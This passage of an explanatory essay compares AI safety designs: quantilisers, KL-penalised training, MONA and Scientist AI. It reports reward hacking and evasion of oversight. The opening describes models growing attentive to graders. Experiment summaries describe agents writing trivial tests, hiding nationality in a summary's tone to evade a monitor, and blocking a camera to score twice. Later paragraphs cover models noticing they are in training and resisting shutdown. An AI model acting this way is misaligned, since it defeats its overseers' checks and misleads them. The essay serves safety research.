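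There is little public data on how character changes over a long training run. The o3 versions show a growing tendency to follow the grader, but they had none of the safety training that might have counteracted it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurements of Claude Fable 5. As training went on, the model's internal activity increasingly distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that weren't, and its unspoken reasoning about graders increased. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. These measurements cover one trait, and a model could become more attentive to its graders while remaining kind and honest elsewhere.

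Carlsmith questions whether the character has to be human. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that training will give AI systems strange drives that prove catastrophic once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith accepts that strange drives are likely, and that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would produce a terrible future. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that this leaves more room for error. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably without seeing them as people do, even though some altered pictures would fool it but not a person. Similarly, an AI's reasons for leaving its off switch alone could be quite unlike a person's, provided they work in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

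Carlsmith also argues that human text helps even if the resulting motives are strange. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because early humans had no concept of genes. A language model learns what honesty and harm mean before reward training begins, so reward training can build on those concepts. He concedes that understanding honesty doesn't make a model honest, and that people will find it harder to predict how unfamiliar motives apply in new situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AI that is smarter than people. If developers have to do so with early systems, he wants them to move to a safer arrangement as quickly as possible.

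## Designs that try to combine novelty with control

AlphaGo's move 37 and PlayFun's paused game both came from a search for high scores, so anyone who wants surprises like move 37 without ones like the paused game has to restrict the search. Quantilisers and penalised reward training limit how far a system can depart from human behaviour. MONA limits how far ahead a system is rewarded for planning during training, and Scientist AI is trained without any rewards for real-world consequences.

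### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilisers in a 2016 paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantiliser needs a score and a distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 0.01, it picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what people might do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

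Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them sum to 1. The discarded actions get 0. For every action, therefore,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

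$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times what a person would cause. If the human figure is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the limit is 0.1. This limit holds even if nobody defines harm, which is useful because a maximiser is likely to cause the harms that designers forget.

How close the quantiliser comes to the limit depends on whether harmful actions tend to score highly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the business plans people would write involves fraud, and the score is forecast profit. If fraud makes no difference to the forecast, about 1 in 1,000 of the quantiliser's plans will be fraudulent. If every fraudulent plan ranks in the top 1%, the figure rises to 1 in 10. A maximiser would commit fraud every time if the plan with the highest forecast profit was fraudulent.

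The limit also restricts novelty. If a human has a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time. It would play the move reliably only if q were 0.0001, which would raise the limit on harm to 10,000 times the human level. If a human would never take some action, D(a) is 0 and the quantiliser won't take it at any q, whatever the result would be. This excludes bizarre discoveries as well as bizarre disasters.

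Picking the best of k samples from an imitator has a similar limit. An action can be picked only if it appears among the samples, so it becomes at most k times as likely as it was under the imitator. If a developer picks the best of 100 answers, the expected harm is at most 100 times the imitator's.

MIRI also considers the objection that any system aiming for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the job. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if the people whose behaviour it draws on would hardly ever do so.

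Repeated choices are a bigger problem. Suppose a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses one action a day for ten days. Each action can be up to 10 times as likely as if a person were choosing, so a particular sequence of ten can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination, as when ten small payments together empty an account. Applying q = 0.1 to the whole ten-day plan restores the tenfold limit, but if that limit is spread evenly over the days, each action can be only about 26% more likely than with a person.

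Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. If ordinary actions have both large unscored benefits and large unscored harms, the two may cancel out when people act, while a quantiliser keeps the harms and discards the benefits. If neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

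Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing. In one task, a car was rewarded for being far to the right, so the reward-trained agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish line. In another, a robot meant to walk was rewarded for leaning forward, and fell over. In a pinball game, the reward-trained agent trapped the ball between two bumpers. Judged by what Carey wanted, quantilisers did better than the reward-trained agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the walking task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. The theorem applied only to the pinball game, so practical success did not follow the theory closely.

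### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

Developers of language models more often use a softer restriction. They train the model on reward but subtract a penalty when it departs from the base model. If p(y) is the trained model's probability for answer y, training maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\text{base}(y)}$$

The second sum is the *KL divergence* from the base model. It is large when the trained model often gives answers that the base model would hardly ever give, and β sets how much this counts. Now define

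$$p^*(y) = \frac{\text{base}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the first formula turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p\*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is p\*. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) calls policies like this pseudo-posteriors, because the base model plays the part of a prior belief and the reward plays the part of evidence.

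Suppose an ordinary answer earns 0.5 and a strange one earns 1, and the base model gives the strange answer once in a million times. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives it about once in 7,000 times. With β = 0.05, it does so about 2% of the time, and with β = 0.02, almost every time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. A quantiliser has the same kind of cap, but this one rises from about 22,000 at β = 0.1 to 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02.

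Another difficulty arises when the base model only approximates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, whereas safety depends on keeping it close to the person. For example, a person might never take a certain action, while an imitator that has seen limited data gives it a probability of 1 in a million. An agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person.

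They prove that this gap can be dangerous even with an ideal imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and favours short ones. Suppose something happens for the first time, and it is simple to describe. For any explanation of what the person has done so far, there is another that agrees with it up to that event and then has the person maximise reward, so both fit the data equally well. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore start maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits, or 13.9 in the units above, no matter how long it then acts or how well the people in the data behaved.

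More data helps very little. As the imitator learns what people do in more situations, an event has to be more complex to be unprecedented, but the theorem shows that this required complexity grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

To look for the same effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. A fixed penalty was hard to tune, so instead of setting β, the researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

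The agent learned to say nothing when playing the teacher. The student then usually said nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so silence was a safe way to earn reward. With a budget of 20, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. It used most of the budget in the first few turns, because once the conversation had become a run of blank lines, the base model predicted more of them.

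A budget of 10 lets the agent behave in ways that the base model would about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from real people's than from the base model's imitation of them. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the base model's teacher beat the budget-20 agent 89% of the time. When the same total budget was spread over longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, so a developer who looks only at the average penalty per token would miss the problem.

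The experiment supports only part of the theorem. Silence was simple, and the agent could switch to it easily, but the theory requires a behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence was simple for other reasons. The agent was also far too weak to do anything catastrophic. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems that have to deal with new situations, which is where discoveries happen.

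Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person gives it. If three explanations put the probability of an action at 0.2, 0.05 and 0, an imitator that weighted them equally would assign it 0.083, but the pessimistic one assigns it 0. The probabilities may sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the system asks a person for help. The guarantee that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in 2022 relies on this imitator. As long as the true explanation stays among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person.

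Nobody yet knows how to approximate this design well for a large model. It would also ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues also accept some loss of novelty, and expect performance that is "decently-superhuman" rather than the best possible.

### MONA

Reward training can teach an agent to take a step that is useless in itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent this by changing what each step gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with its own reward and everything that follows:

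$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it with

$$r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

The approval is based on the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing the step's results. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer thought each step looked like progress.

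Farquhar and colleagues prove that such training gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad step sound useful. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a Gemini model turned a programming request into ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model received less measured reward, but its code did better on good tests the researchers had held back.

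In the second, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on that summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone instead. For applicants with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low if the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little disposable income was left if the applicant was English. The monitor did not detect this, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

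The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in to score twice. The MONA agent didn't, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not value it. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning horizon that was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

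The method stops working if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the outcome served as approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy detected it. This is a problem for research, where people normally judge an idea by its results.

MONA also does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, a model could still write code that just lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch, and advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

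"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" accepts that MONA gives up some good strategies. It says that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because the move's value surprised the experts who would have been giving the approval. An agent could still exceed what people do, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The overseer could be a research team or a prediction market, which would recognise more good steps but might also approve a trick because it expects the trick to earn reward.

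Mathematics shows how much MONA's losses can vary. Experts expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts, so an overseer might have given little approval to the first steps of a proof that used only old ones. But a reliable proof checker can judge any complete proof, even a surprising one. If a model writes the whole proof as one step, MONA might lose very little. Nobody has such a checker in a laboratory or a company, so the overseer's imagination matters much more there.

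Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems, because those systems could do only limited harm. They thought MONA might become necessary once agents could do serious damage in ways that monitors miss. Training against a weak monitor can bring that point sooner, as the loan model shows.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes separating understanding the world from acting in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes such a system, Scientist AI, which explains and predicts without having goals. One intended use is helping researchers build even more intelligent AI more safely than they could with agents.

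Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how Scientist AI would work. An ordinary base model trained on a scam email learns to continue it. Scientist AI would instead record that someone wrote the email and try to explain why. Its training data must therefore separate facts, such as measurements and checked proofs, from *communication acts*, such as "this author claimed that X". Its central part, the Predictor, then estimates the probability that X is true, given all the data.

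In principle, this avoids imitators' tendency to repeat popular misconceptions. The Predictor could treat a popular belief or an accepted scientific theory as something to explain, and still give it a low probability if measurements contradicted it. But most human text consists of claims rather than measurements, and Bengio and colleagues assume but have not shown that what the Predictor learns about truth in well-measured fields will carry over to other fields.

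A second component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses that would account for the data. The Predictor assigns each one a probability, and training favours hypotheses that improve the Predictor's predictions. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof, which could justify more confidence than a direct guess. Its proposals must be written in words, mathematics or code so that people can inspect them. The Explainer could introduce a new concept by defining it in those terms, though no published result shows that it can.

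A program could use the same probabilities to suggest experiments, by working out which one would be most informative on average. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that comes out positive half the time under both theories is useless for choosing between them. One that comes out positive 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 on average, so the program would recommend that one.

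The main safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The Predictor may forecast that publishing a warning will cause a bank run, but training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing one. During use, the Predictor also serves as a *guardrail* by estimating how much an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm. If the limit is a tenfold increase in the odds, the system withholds an answer that would raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000.

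Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor all the same:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

They group all the Predictors that could exist at the random start of training by how well each one fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

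They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training directly rewards that coordination. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither number was measured. If a trait that improves predictions also happened to accompany dangerous behaviour, C would be large. The bound covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones. It also defines danger by what a good reasoner could anticipate from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

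LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right for the Predictor alone, but a whole research system still involves a trade-off in how much it is allowed to do with the predictions.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant that August for work on Scientist AI, including generating trustworthy hypotheses. LawZero's main product so far is the safety case, which specifies what the data preparation must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that no full-scale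 version existed then.

LawZero has also experimented on existing models by disturbing their internal activations on one sentence of a text. It reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use during training. A model might therefore be able to notice that it is in training, which would make its good behaviour during training less informative.

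Critics can object that choosing which experiments to run reintroduces goals. Picking the most informative of ten proposed experiments needs only a standard for that task, since the system can raise its score only by choosing a better experiment from the list. But a scientist also decides which questions matter, and may spend years building equipment to answer them. A system that tried to learn as much physics as possible would have the usual reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if knowledge were its only goal.

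Bengio and colleagues place any such agency in a *scaffold*, which is ordinary code around the Predictor. People can read the scaffold's criteria, and the guardrail can block its actions. This is safer than a hidden goal in a network's weights, but their proof explicitly excludes agents built on the Predictor. The proof also doesn't fully address feedback from experiments, whose results can't affect the current Predictor's training but can enter the training data for the next one. Whoever chooses the experiments therefore partly chooses what the next Predictor learns, while the proof assumes that nobody has slanted the data.

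The objection is much weaker if people choose the questions and approve each experiment. But research would then go only as fast as those people could work, and Gwern's economic argument implies that laboratories would be tempted to leave them out. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions, so it will have to answer the objection in practice.

| Design | Novelty | Control | Known failure |
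|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The best of what people might do, but almost nothing they would practically never do | Expected harm at most 1/q times the human level | Harm can build up over repeated choices |
| Reward with a penalty | Modest or very large, depending on the penalty | Keeps the agent near the base model, which may not mean near people | Can switch cheaply to simple, unhuman behaviour in new situations |
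| MONA | Steps that an overseer can recognise as good, even if nobody would have thought of them | Training gives no incentive to set up later rewards | Tricks within a single step, or approval that depends on results |
| Scientist AI | New explanations and suggested experiments, with no large-scale results yet | A small chance of hidden goals in the Predictor, on untested assumptions | The proof does not cover an agent that uses the Predictor to choose and run experiments |
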